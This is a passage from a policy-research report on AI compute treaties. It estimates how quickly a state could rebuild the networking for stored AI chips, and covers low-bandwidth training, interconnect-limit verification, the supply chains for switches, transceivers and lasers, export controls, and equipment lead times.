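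Some developers have gone further and trained models over the public internet. The largest of these models appears to be Covenant-72B, from 2026, with 72 billion parameters. These projects have used relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the largest runs by three companies doing this kind of training, including a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, at a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

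### Whether it would work at the frontier

The published tests of low-bandwidth training are far smaller than the runs a treaty would aim to prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one assessment that nobody yet knows how well these methods can keep pace with frontier training. It also quotes a warning that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because developers can now distribute large training runs with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

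There is some reason to expect the methods to scale. Charles and colleagues trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and the penalty for using eight groups shrank steadily from 3.9% to 1.1%. They then predicted the right settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters and confirmed the predictions by training those models. They also simulated the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, though not how good the resulting model would be. Ordinary training needed 324 Gb/s between sites for 95% efficiency, and DiLoCo with $H = 100$ needed 34 Gb/s. (The 324 Gb/s figure is lower than Scher and Thiergart's 131 GB/s, or about 1,050 Gb/s, mainly because the simulation assumes steps of 26 seconds instead of 6.2.) For 50% efficiency, DiLoCo needed 2 Gb/s.

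Compression seems to have a limit. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model rose by only 0.09% with four bits per value, but by 32% with two bits, which makes the model useless. More sophisticated schemes may do better, though the team did not test them.

There are also doubts about how well the models perform after training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare only loss and similar measures, and neglect performance on real tasks after fine-tuning. The paper's own DiLoCo model did worse than an ordinary one. Google's team blames that implementation, but its own 5-billion-parameter models gave mixed results after fine-tuning. The DiLoCo version scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8 for the ordinary version, but 18.6 against 21.4 on a test of knowledge. Not everyone accepts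 that the communication problem is solved, either. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, says DiLoCo's exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth and are easily disrupted by slow or failing groups.

The number of groups is probably the most important uncertainty for stored chips. Google's experiments used at most 16 groups, and quality was already slightly lower at 16. A stockpile of 100,000 H100s in pods of 128 would form 781 groups. If the state used eight groups, each would contain 12,500 chips and need its own working scale-out network. The evidence that low-communication training can replace the links between large clusters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can replace the network inside them. A state with enough switches for several clusters of thousands of chips could plausibly combine them over ordinary long-distance fibre. The published experiments don't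 show that a state with only isolated servers could do the same.

Some of the evidence that frontier developers no longer need to train at a single site concerns large clusters with good links between them. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), developers have trained several frontier models with chips in more than one data centre. Google's first Gemini model was among them, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* likewise argues that, contrary to the common view, large runs don't need one contiguous site. It considers data centres that each have hundreds of megawatts of power, enough for more than 100,000 fully networked H100s.

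Even a perfect network would limit training runs, but only runs larger than those that matter here. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data starts to constrain runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would take more than six years to do that much computation.

### Running models and reinforcement learning

Slow links hinder running a finished model much less than training one, because each copy answers its own requests and has no gradients to share. Only the text of the questions and answers has to travel to and from the chips that hold a copy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B would take in at most 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s), about 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic of the same pod in training. The chips that run one copy still need fast links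 to each other. At two bytes per parameter, this model does not fit into a server of eight H100s, so each copy needs at least two connected servers.

Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developers update the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation can go into generating text, which separate copies can do independently. Suppose that generation takes a share $g$ of the computation and that poor networking slows only the rest. The efficiency of the whole process is then

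$$e_\text{total} = \frac{1}{g + (1-g)/e}.$$

If $g$ is 80% and the updates run at 10% efficiency, the whole process still runs at 36% efficiency, or 69% if $g$ is 95%. The copies also need the updated parameters from time to time. Sending 810 GB to a copy once an hour requires an average of 1.8 Gb/s, in one direction only.

A state that already had a capable model when it left a treaty could therefore improve it through reinforcement learning before most of its network was in place. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern that if developers came to use most of their compute to generate training data with models, slow links would no longer hold them back much. It is not known how far such methods could improve a model without another large round of ordinary training, and the answer may matter more for a treaty than any of the bandwidth figures.

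### Interconnect limits as a verification method

A proposal for checking chips that remain in use also relies on the gap between training and running a model. Under an interconnect limit, the chips in a pod keep their fast links to one another, but only a very slow connection leads out of the pod. Inspectors can check the cables and install cameras without seeing the owner's code, data or models.

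Scher and Thiergart proposed an illustrative bandwidth limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, for pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B requires 131 GB/s. They assumed that low-communication methods would make exchanges a hundred times rarer and compression would make each a hundred times smaller, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). The limit is meant to slow even this kind of training by about a factor of 100, but it is still above the 85 KB/s needed to serve text. They also tested the limit against pipeline parallelism, the form of splitting that needs the least bandwidth between pods. Even with a further hundredfold gain from compression and similar techniques, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

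At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the proposal includes a physical switch that allows full speed at set times, for example once every 48 hours. Pods that produce images or video might need a looser limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an earlier proposal, calls for slower copper links between racks, which would leave about 100 MB/s, or 0.8 Gb/s. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo reached 50% efficiency on the Llama model with 0.7 Gb/s when the groups exchanged data every 300 steps. That simulation ignores the quality lost by using many small groups, but it suggests that the copper links would be a much weaker barrier than they appear.

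Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on real hardware in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, and measured the traffic between the servers during three kinds of work:

- For ordinary training they ran two small models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The average traffic was 2–3 GB/s.
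- For permitted use they had models generate text, images and video. Text needed about 10 KB/s, and images, the most demanding, reached about 700 KB/s.
- For low-communication training they ran DiLoCo on the same Llama model with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150–200 MB/s.

An alarm set at 1 MB/s distinguished both kinds of training from all permitted work, except when a server first loads a model. A hard cap at the same rate would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

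The test was very small, using only four chips without NVLink. The monitoring software also ran on the machines it was checking, so an owner could falsify its reports. A treaty would need tamper-resistant hardware instead. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge these weaknesses. They also warn that the limits may not work against reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters, neither of which they tested.

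The gap between the bandwidth needed for permitted work and for forbidden work also seems to be shrinking. For DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 recent chips serving users may need 1.4 MB/s, which is above their threshold. Ordinary training of that model would need about 134 GB/s each way. With the same ten-thousandfold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, it would need 13 MB/s, or nine times as much as serving users, compared with about 150 times in the 2024 example. Compressing the text would widen the gap again, and the assumed reduction is generous given how badly two-bit compression performed. Even so, inspectors could not keep the same limit for years.

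Interconnect limits offer little protection once a state decides to leave the treaty. Scher and Thiergart say governments could easily lift the limits, which they count as an advantage if large training runs become safe and a drawback if a government breaches the treaty. With the switchable equipment they describe, the fast links would already be installed and connected.

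## Who makes the equipment, and who could cut off whom?

A state that lost its switches and transceivers under a treaty would have to buy or make replacements. American companies design most of the switch chips, and Chinese companies assemble most of the transceivers. The most important lasers and processors inside those transceivers come mainly from American and Japanese companies. The United States and China therefore depend on each other for different parts.

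### Switches and switch chips

Nvidia is the only supplier of NVLink switches and practically the only supplier of current InfiniBand switches, a business it gained by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. Neither monopoly would matter much to a state that had stored its racks intact and could connect them with Ethernet.

Broadcom is the largest seller of Ethernet switch chips, and Marvell and Nvidia are its main competitors. Cisco and Huawei also design switch chips, largely for their own products. Market shares are hard to compare, since Broadcom and Marvell sell chips to other manufacturers while Nvidia mostly sells finished switches. The American designers all rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced switch chips, so the United States would also lose most of its new supply if TSMC stopped deliveries.

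Many more companies can assemble switches. Accton in Taiwan and Celestica in Canada build them for cloud companies, while Arista and Cisco sell under their own names and leave much of the assembly to contractors. A state could replace one assembler with another fairly easily if it had the chips. But assemblers have also been short of parts. Jing (2026), in *Accton says AI networking demand is rising as it expands capacity*, reports that Accton faced supply shortages and capacity limits as demand grew.

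### Transceivers

Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company, is the largest maker of transceivers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Innolight earned 27% of data-centre transceiver revenue in 2025, followed by the American company Coherent with 17% and the Chinese company Eoptolink. Lumentum, another American company, earned 6%. Chinese companies together had about 60% of revenue and nearly two-thirds of units.

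Innolight's lead seems to have grown since then. Cignal AI (2026), which measures the slightly different market for data-communication optics, puts Innolight's share at 34% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. Innolight, Eoptolink and a third Chinese company, HG Genuine, together had 51%.

These companies sell mostly to foreign customers. Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78%, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). For the fastest modules (800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s), Counterpoint Research puts the overseas share for leading Chinese makers above 90%.

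Some production has also moved out of China. Innolight and Eoptolink have opened large automated lines in Thailand. According to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, by 2025 the leading makers' foreign plants could meet American demand on their own. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) describes American companies outsourcing to the same region. In a crisis, Beijing could order a Chinese parent company to stop shipments from Thailand, but the Thai government could try to keep the plant running. It is hard to predict which would succeed.

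### Lasers, signal-processing chips and raw materials

Innolight and Eoptolink buy their fast signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell, which Counterpoint Research calls a duopoly. *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, reports that China has a fairly complete supply chain for transceivers but still relies on American developers for the main processor chip.

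Two kinds of laser matter most. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and a modulator on one chip and suits the fastest and longest links. A continuous-wave laser supplies steady light to a separate modulator, often made of silicon. According to TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026), Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric have about 72% of the EML market. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric lead in continuous-wave lasers. Chinese companies had 16% of the world's capacity to make the two kinds in 2025, though TrendForce expects their share to reach 28% by 2028 (*China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing*, 2026).

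Manufacturers grow these lasers on wafers of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light at the wavelengths used in fibre. Three companies sell over 90% of the wafers. The newsletter Global Semi Research puts the market share of Japan's Sumitomo Electric at about 42%, the American company AXT at 36% and Japan's JX at 13%. Another newsletter, P Equity Research, gives nearly the same figures, though the two may rely on the same sources. AXT makes most of its wafers through a subsidiary in China, so its American ownership gives the United States little security of supply.

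Large buyers are already reserving supplies. Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which together hold most of the world's capacity for turning indium phosphide wafers into lasers, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). Lumentum's chief executive put the shortfall at 30% of customers' needs. A state that ordered lasers after breaking a treaty would have to compete with customers who had paid for priority, unless it could requisition the lasers.

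Fibre has more suppliers, including Corning in the United States, Fujikura in Japan and YOFC in China. It is also scarce. A manager at one supplier told Nikkei Asia that large data-centre customers had taken all the available capacity. Corning plans a tenfold expansion in the United States under a deal with Nvidia.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Do one to three firms dominate? | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
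| NVLink and InfiniBand switches | Nvidia | Yes, one | Huawei has its own alternative |
| Ethernet switch chips | Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia | Yes | Behind, but Huawei designs its own |
| Switch assembly | Accton, Celestica, Cisco, Huawei | No | Strong |
| Transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Partly, the top three have at least half | About 60% of revenue |
| Signal-processing chips | Broadcom, Marvell | Yes, two | Weak |
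| EML lasers | Lumentum, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | Yes, 72% | Weak but growing |
| Continuous-wave lasers | Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent | Largely | Weak but growing |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | Yes, over 90% | Hosts most of AXT's production |
| Fibre | Corning, Fujikura, YOFC | No | Strong |

### The proposed US ban on Chinese transceivers

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. According to Aaj TV's version of the report, *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), the FCC would ban all new models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting data centres. Cignal AI rejects the security argument,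 pointing out that a transceiver has no storage and no outside management connection of its own.

The ban was still only a proposal in mid-October. Press reports often connect it with a separate FCC order, FCC 26-50, which the commission adopted on July 22. That order denies authorisation to devices containing certain logic components from companies on the FCC's Covered List of security risks. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in September, in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, that Chinese transceivers had escaped the order's restrictions. The order took effect on October 13. CFi.CN's *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026) confirms that complete modules were not on the controlled list, but adds that some chips inside them could in theory fall under the rule. Because the order predates the draft ban that Reuters reported, the omission of transceivers doesn't prove that the FCC has abandoned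 the ban.

Most analysts expected a ban to hurt American buyers. Counterpoint Research thinks that Western suppliers could not replace the output of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months, and that the largest new clusters could start several quarters late. Cignal AI thinks replacement would take years, and that the hardest part would be assembly, testing and winning customers' approval for new production lines, because most high-end lasers already come from outside China. Two large networking vendors interviewed for Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* went further and said a ban could derail the American build-out. They would have to find new suppliers themselves, so they had reason to stress the difficulty.

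Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% in a day in response to the report, while those of Applied Optoelectronics, a small American maker, rose 18%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*. Cignal AI did not expect the measure to last and left its forecasts unchanged.

The forecasts of long delays assume that American cloud companies would keep building at their 2026 pace. Under a treaty that limited AI training, these companies would probably need far fewer transceivers, and a state reviving stored chips would have less competition for the remaining supply.

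### China's export controls

China can restrict materials that transceiver makers need. On February 4, 2025, it announced export controls on items related to indium and four other metals, according to IEA's *Decision to implement export controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium* (2025). Exporters of indium phosphide now need a licence. According to Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact*, China refines around 70% of the world's indium, and AXT didn't receive its first permit until late June 2025. The price of a six-inch indium phosphide wafer rose from roughly $1,400 to about $5,000 after the controls began. Demand for lasers also surged in this period, so the controls probably don't explain the whole increase.

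In October 2025, China threatened to go much further. It announced that foreign exporters would need its approval to sell certain goods containing even traces of some Chinese rare earths, including AI-related components made in other countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, 2025). Cignal AI says rare earths give Beijing strong leverage because controls could cut off the supply of optical isolators, small parts that protect lasers from reflected light.

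After a trade truce, China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026. It also suspended tighter restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium to the United States until November 27, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Manufacturers use gallium in some short-range lasers and germanium in optical fibre. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* notes that the Chinese announcement did not mention the 2023 licensing requirement for gallium, so it is unclear whether that requirement still applies. If China keeps requiring licences, it can respond to a treaty violation within days by withholding them.

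### Could China build a network from its own parts?

The best test is Huawei's CloudMatrix384, the system of 384 AI chips described earlier. It doesn't use Nvidia or Broadcom switches, because Huawei designed the scale-up network itself. In September 2025 the company announced a larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 160 optically linked cabinets with 8,192 AI chips. Huawei can evidently design a large network, but that doesn't prove it can obtain every part inside China.

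Huawei's supply of switch chips is uncertain. Since 2020, US export rules have kept TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, which now depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's best production lines also have to supply AI chips. In a revival, the AI chips would already exist, so SMIC could use more of its capacity for switch chips. If inspectors had destroyed only the separate switch racks, Huawei would need to replace 112 switch chips for every 384 AI chips, or about 29,000 for 100,000 AI chips.

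The system would also need 5,376 optical modules if each module served two of the links between the servers and the separate switches, as in Nvidia's Rubin design. That is 14 modules per AI chip, compared with six in the textbook three-tier network. Chinese factories could easily assemble this many, particularly if they stopped exporting.

Chinese companies could probably make enough lasers for a single cluster too. Judging by TrendForce's figures, their capacity in 2025 was roughly four million EML and continuous-wave lasers a month. A typical 400 Gb/s module with EMLs uses four, so the 393,216 modules in the textbook network for 65,536 chips would need less than two weeks of that capacity. This estimate is optimistic because some Chinese lasers may be too slow or unreliable for such modules, and existing customers would have to wait.

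Signal-processing chips are China's clearest gap. China could use up existing stocks, take modules out of ordinary data centres, build short-range modules that omit the chip, or accept lower speeds. According to Counterpoint Research, export controls on AI chips already limit Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters that use 100 and 400 Gb/s links. A slower network might be enough for a job like Meta's Llama run.

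China could therefore probably connect one large cluster without American parts, although the network would use more space and power than an American one. Doing the same for all its data centres would be much harder. China could fall further behind if co-packaged optics replace plug-in modules, since 华尔街见闻 reports that foreign chipmakers such as TSMC lead in making the silicon optical parts.

### Could the United States do without Chinese transceivers?

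American companies have the switch designs, signal-processing chips and many of the lasers, but too few assembly lines. Cignal AI doubts that Coherent, Lumentum and the other non-Chinese suppliers could fill the gap soon. Some of Coherent's factories are in China. Applied Optoelectronics had $81 million of revenue in this market in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Innolight's $2.6 billion. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet could expand, but they were already short of parts.

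One training cluster would need only a small part of what non-Chinese companies already make. Cignal AI puts the whole market at $7.7 billion in that quarter, and non-Chinese companies had about 40% of it, or $3.1 billion. At the $719 per module used earlier, the transceivers for 65,536 H100s in a three-tier network would cost about $280 million, or 9% of non-Chinese sales that quarter. Ten such clusters would need nearly all the transceivers non-Chinese companies sold in the quarter.

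The estimate leaves out several difficulties. The sales figure may include parts as well as finished modules, and not every module would fit a given switch. On the other hand, the US government could requisition modules from data centres that remained open, and engineers could use copper for the shortest links.

A Chinese embargo on indium phosphide would make new lasers harder to obtain, but it would probably matter more in a long confrontation than in the first few months. American companies could use their stocks and buy from Japan. The Japanese government would have considerable influence in either case, because Japanese companies sell more than half of the wafers and a large share of the lasers.

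Losing Chinese transceiver suppliers would seriously slow a national expansion of AI data centres, but it might barely delay a government that wanted one or two large clusters and could decide who received the available parts. The fears about a US ban on Chinese transceivers are therefore of little use for estimating how long a breakout would take.

### Unequal delays and the politics of a treaty

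Destroying the same equipment would delay some states much more than others. Suppose two states each need four months to provide power and cooling, but the first can replace its network in three months and the second needs nine. By the formula given earlier, destroying the network adds nothing to the first state's breakout time and five months to the second's. The second state might reasonably object that the rule restrains it alone.

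How quickly each country could replace the equipment would also depend on what a treaty covered. If it covered only transceivers, China could use its assembly lines to replace them, while the United States would start with a smaller industry. If it covered only switches, the United States would have better chip designs and access to TSMC, while China would have to rely on SMIC. Covering both would be easier to present as fair, though it would not make the two countries' delays equal.

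States that make neither switch chips nor transceivers would be in the weakest position. A country like this that had imported tens of thousands of AI chips would need foreign suppliers for both. If the United States, China, Japan and Taiwan all refused to sell to it, it might have to rely on smuggling or on equipment already inside its borders. It would therefore have more reason than the United States or China to resist the destruction of its network. It might prefer sealed storage, which would let it recover the equipment if the treaty ended.

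Negotiators would also have to allow for changes in the market. TrendForce forecasts that China's share of laser capacity will rise by more than two-thirds between 2025 and 2028, and Nvidia's investments may enlarge the American laser industry over the same period. A rule that imposed similar delays on both countries when they signed the treaty could therefore favour one of them a few years later.

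## How long would replacement equipment take to arrive?

In late 2026, many buyers of networking equipment wait a year or more. They spend most of that time waiting behind earlier orders, and a government reviving stored chips could move itself to the front of the queue. Existing factories could make the transceivers for a cluster of 65,536 chips in a few days, because the cluster needs few parts relative to the size of the industry. The wait would be much longer if the government wanted to connect millions of chips, or if a treaty had left the factories idle or dismantled.

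### Lead times in late 2026

A product's lead time is the time from order to delivery. Published figures for networking equipment measure several different things, and some come from companies that benefit when customers order early.

The available delivery times are for IT infrastructure in general, so switches alone may be quicker or slower. *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* (Desmond, 2026) quotes Matt Kimball, an analyst at the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, who says that companies with 1,000 to 10,000 servers that were used to waiting 30 to 45 days now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. Switches need less memory than servers, but their makers have to compete for it with the largest cloud companies. *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026)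 reports that circuit boards and passive components (simple parts such as capacitors) are also scarce.

For transceivers used inside data centres, analysts usually report the size of the shortage instead of how long delivery takes. In August 2026, demand was roughly 30% above supply, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*. That would leave a little under a quarter of demand unmet. Cloud companies that used to buy from two or three suppliers now buy from five to seven, and have to test each supplier's products. Some reserve output years ahead. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* describes a contract for Applied Optoelectronics to supply one cloud company with 800 Gb/s transceivers and lasers from December 2026 to December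 2030.

Lasers have the longest queues. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) reported that Nvidia had reserved so much EML capacity that lead times stretched beyond 2027. Lumentum, the leading EML maker, has reported that demand exceeds its capacity by a growing margin. The shortfall was roughly 30% in 2025, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026), and more than 30%, according to management comments in MarketBeat's *Lumentum Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. By October 2026 the company had sold all its output until early 2029, and customers were queueing for 2030 supply. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said it would fail to meet about 70% of demand for some products until the end of 2027, and about 30% for others until the end of 2028 (Antipov (2026), in *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали до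 2029 года*).

Hurlston has an incentive to describe the shortage as severe. Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO says the indium phosphide shortage will become worse than memory* points out that Lumentum's valuation depends on the shortage continuing. The same article cites an April 2026 forecast by the market research firm LightCounting, which also put transceiver demand about 30% above supply but expected the shortages to end. Customers who fear a shortage often order the same parts from several suppliers, so some of the unmet demand may be duplicate orders.

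The most often repeated figure is for telecom equipment and comes from a November 2026 white paper by RETN, a long-distance network operator, on how AI data centres affect its industry. Optical equipment that once arrived in about three months now generally takes 12 to 15 months, and some orders take 18 months or more, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026) reports that RETN also concedes many operators made their own position worse by postponing upgrades to save money.

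RETN sells connections to data-centre developers and wants them to involve network operators two to five years before a site opens, so it has a commercial reason to stress the delays. But the research firm Dell'Oro Group also found long delays, with major vendors quoting delivery dates as late as 2028 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro*). However, this equipment mostly carries data between sites, sometimes over hundreds of kilometres. A state that put its whole cluster in one building would need little of it, so the increase from 3 months to 18 is a poor estimate of how long a revival would take.

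Lead times for fibre cable have reached a year in some cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*. Two large Chinese makers, Hengtong and FiberHome, are running at full capacity, and the wait for some of their products has grown from weeks to months. RETN expects the fibre shortage to last until at least 2028. It estimates that the average spot price in 2026 could be 2.8 to more than five times the 2025 level, though the largest customers usually buy under long-term contracts instead of at spot prices. Copper cables for short links contain no lasers or glass fibre, so these shortages should affect them much less.

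### Queues, batches and new factories

A buyer may wait because other customers ordered earlier, because the product takes time to make, or because the supplier has to build a new factory first. These delays can differ by years, and a government can shorten some far more easily than others.

Telecom optical equipment once took three months to arrive and now takes four or five times as long, mostly because orders wait longer in queues. Manufacturers are shipping more than before, but orders have grown faster. Ciena, a large maker of such equipment, entered 2026 with about $5 billion of unfilled orders, and its finance chief called the company "essentially sold out" (Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar*). Some of the wait comes from queues further up the supply chain, since Ciena itself was short of optical components.

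Large customers already wait less than others. As TechInsights notes, Lumentum's shortage forced it to allocate lasers to key customers, and Nvidia paid for priority through its investments. Governments can do more to get priority. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the United States can require American companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. China's government has extensive influence over Chinese manufacturers. Neither government can simply order a laser factory in Japan to give it priority, but equipping one cluster probably wouldn't require that.

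When parts are available, a batch takes roughly as long as it did before the shortage, which was one or two months for ordinary IT equipment and three months for telecom optics. Starting from bare wafers takes longer, since an advanced switch chip typically spends three to five months in fabrication and packaging. Laser makers grow thin crystal layers on a wafer, turn them into lasers, cut the wafer apart and run the lasers for a long time to find the ones that fail early. Another company then builds the lasers that pass into transceivers and tests those.

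A factory running continuously has parts at each of these stages, so if a government took over its output, the first transceivers could leave the factory the same day. Only a factory that had stopped would need a full production cycle before it delivered anything.

Hurlston says that companies like Lumentum need three to five years to add capacity, while *美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急 2029年初产能已售罄* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经, puts most expansion projects in the optical supply chain at one to three years. Lumentum increased the capacity of its plant near Tokyo twelvefold in two years, as Antipov reports, and plans to spend at least $350 million more there and on a neighbouring site. Its new indium phosphide factory in Greensboro should open in early 2028. Expanding a working plant with experienced staff is evidently much faster than starting a new one.

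The machines that make lasers are scarce too. Electronics360's *The optical interconnect boom has a manufacturing problem* (2026) reports that Veeco, which makes machines for growing the lasers' crystal layers and for other steps, received more than $250 million of orders. It planned to begin deliveries in 2026 and increase them significantly in 2027. Fibre makers have a similar problem with preforms, the glass rods they draw fibre from, because new preform capacity takes up to two years to build.

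Laser makers were on course to double their combined capacity for EML and continuous-wave lasers in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* (2026). Vallo argues that the main shortage is of capacity that meets the demanding standards of large cloud companies, and that raw wafers are a smaller problem. A government in a hurry could get lasers sooner by accepting ones that a cloud company would reject, but engineers would then find more failures when they tested the cluster.

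### How much of the world's output would a revival need?

TrendForce forecast that manufacturers would ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 Gb/s or more in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. The textbook network for 65,536 chips needs 393,216 transceivers, which is

$$\frac{393{,}216}{63{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.62\%, \qquad 0.0062 \times 365 \approx 2.3\ \text{days of world output}.$$

Ten million chips is about half of the world total that Epoch AI counted. If the state revived that many in clusters of 65,536 with the same layout, it would need 60 million transceivers, or 95% of the year's forecast. A single network for all ten million would need even more.

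Some network designs need far fewer parts. The next table applies the same forecast to four of the networks described earlier. The last network has one 400 Gb/s link for each eight-chip server and clusters the size of Meta's. That should be enough for a job like the Llama run, based on the earlier calculation.

| Network | Transceivers per chip | World output needed for 65,536 chips | World output needed for 10 million chips |
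|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, all links optical | 6 | 2.3 days | 11.4 months |
| Three tiers, copper between chips and leaf switches | 4 | 1.5 days | 7.6 months |
| Nvidia's two-tier design for Rubin servers | 2.5 | 1 day | 4.8 months |
| One link per server, two tiers | 0.5 | 5 hours | 1 month |

The comparison is inexact because H100 servers use 400 Gb/s links, while the forecast counts modules of at least twice that speed. Many factories could make either, and an 800 Gb/s module can often serve two 400 Gb/s links, so the table probably overstates the effort for H100s. But no state can obtain the whole world's output. By the earlier revenue estimate, the textbook cluster would need about eight days of non-Chinese suppliers' sales.

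The result for lasers is similar. At four lasers per transceiver, the textbook cluster needs about 1.6 million, roughly one day of the production capacity expected in 2026. Ten million chips would need 240 million lasers, or nearly five months of that capacity. The shortage that Lumentum describes is therefore a small problem for a government that wants a single cluster, though it is serious for an industry that wants hundreds of millions of lasers a year.

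The textbook cluster needs 5,120 switches, which would cost about $205 million at $40,000 each. Arista, one of the main sellers of Ethernet switches, had revenue of $3.04 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the order would equal about six days of its revenue. Switches for ten million chips would cost about $31 billion, or more than two and a half years of Arista's revenue at that rate. This comparison is rough because Arista's revenue includes software and services, and the company has several large competitors. Even so, at the largest scale, switches could take as long to obtain as transceivers, or longer.

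Market researchers' figures for transceiver shipments differ mostly because they count different products. Vallo's figure of over 55 million modules in 2025 is more than double TrendForce's 24 million because it includes 400 Gb/s modules. Yole Group expects about 150 million modules of 800 Gb/s or more "in 2026 and 2027". If that is the total for both years, it fits well with TrendForce's 63 million for 2026, leaving 87 million for 2027. If it means 150 million in each year, ten million chips would need about five months of output instead of eleven. Electronics360 cites another TrendForce count, of 92 million transceivers in 2026, which seems to include slower models. On any of these figures, one cluster would need only days of output.

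### What would a treaty do to the factories?

All of these calculations describe an industry in a boom. A treaty that stopped companies from building larger training clusters would reduce demand, and the effect on a later revival would depend on what happened to the factories in the meantime. The following estimates cover only new equipment and assume that a government can put its own orders first.

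| State of the industry | One cluster of 65,536 chips | Ten million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Working at the 2026 level | A few weeks to three months | About a year or more |
| Working at a tenth of that level | One to four months | Almost ten years unless it expands |
| Idle but intact | Six to nine months | Around two years |
| Production lines and skills gone | One to five years | Longer |

Production would most likely continue, because the MIRI draft would leave inference legal and ordinary cloud services and telecom networks would still need switches and optics. Operators like those RETN describes have postponed upgrades for years, so they would probably take up some of the spare capacity at once. If production continued, a government could divert finished modules from warehouses and factories. Most of the delay would come from finding modules that fit the stored servers and moving them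 to the site. Switches might take longer if the makers held little stock, so the upper limit in the table is three months.

If production fell by 90%, factories would still ship 6.3 million fast transceivers a year. Equipping the textbook cluster would take 23 days of that output, while equipping ten million chips would take nine and a half years. A treaty that shrank the industry could therefore substantially hinder the revival of a whole national stockpile without much delaying the first large training run.

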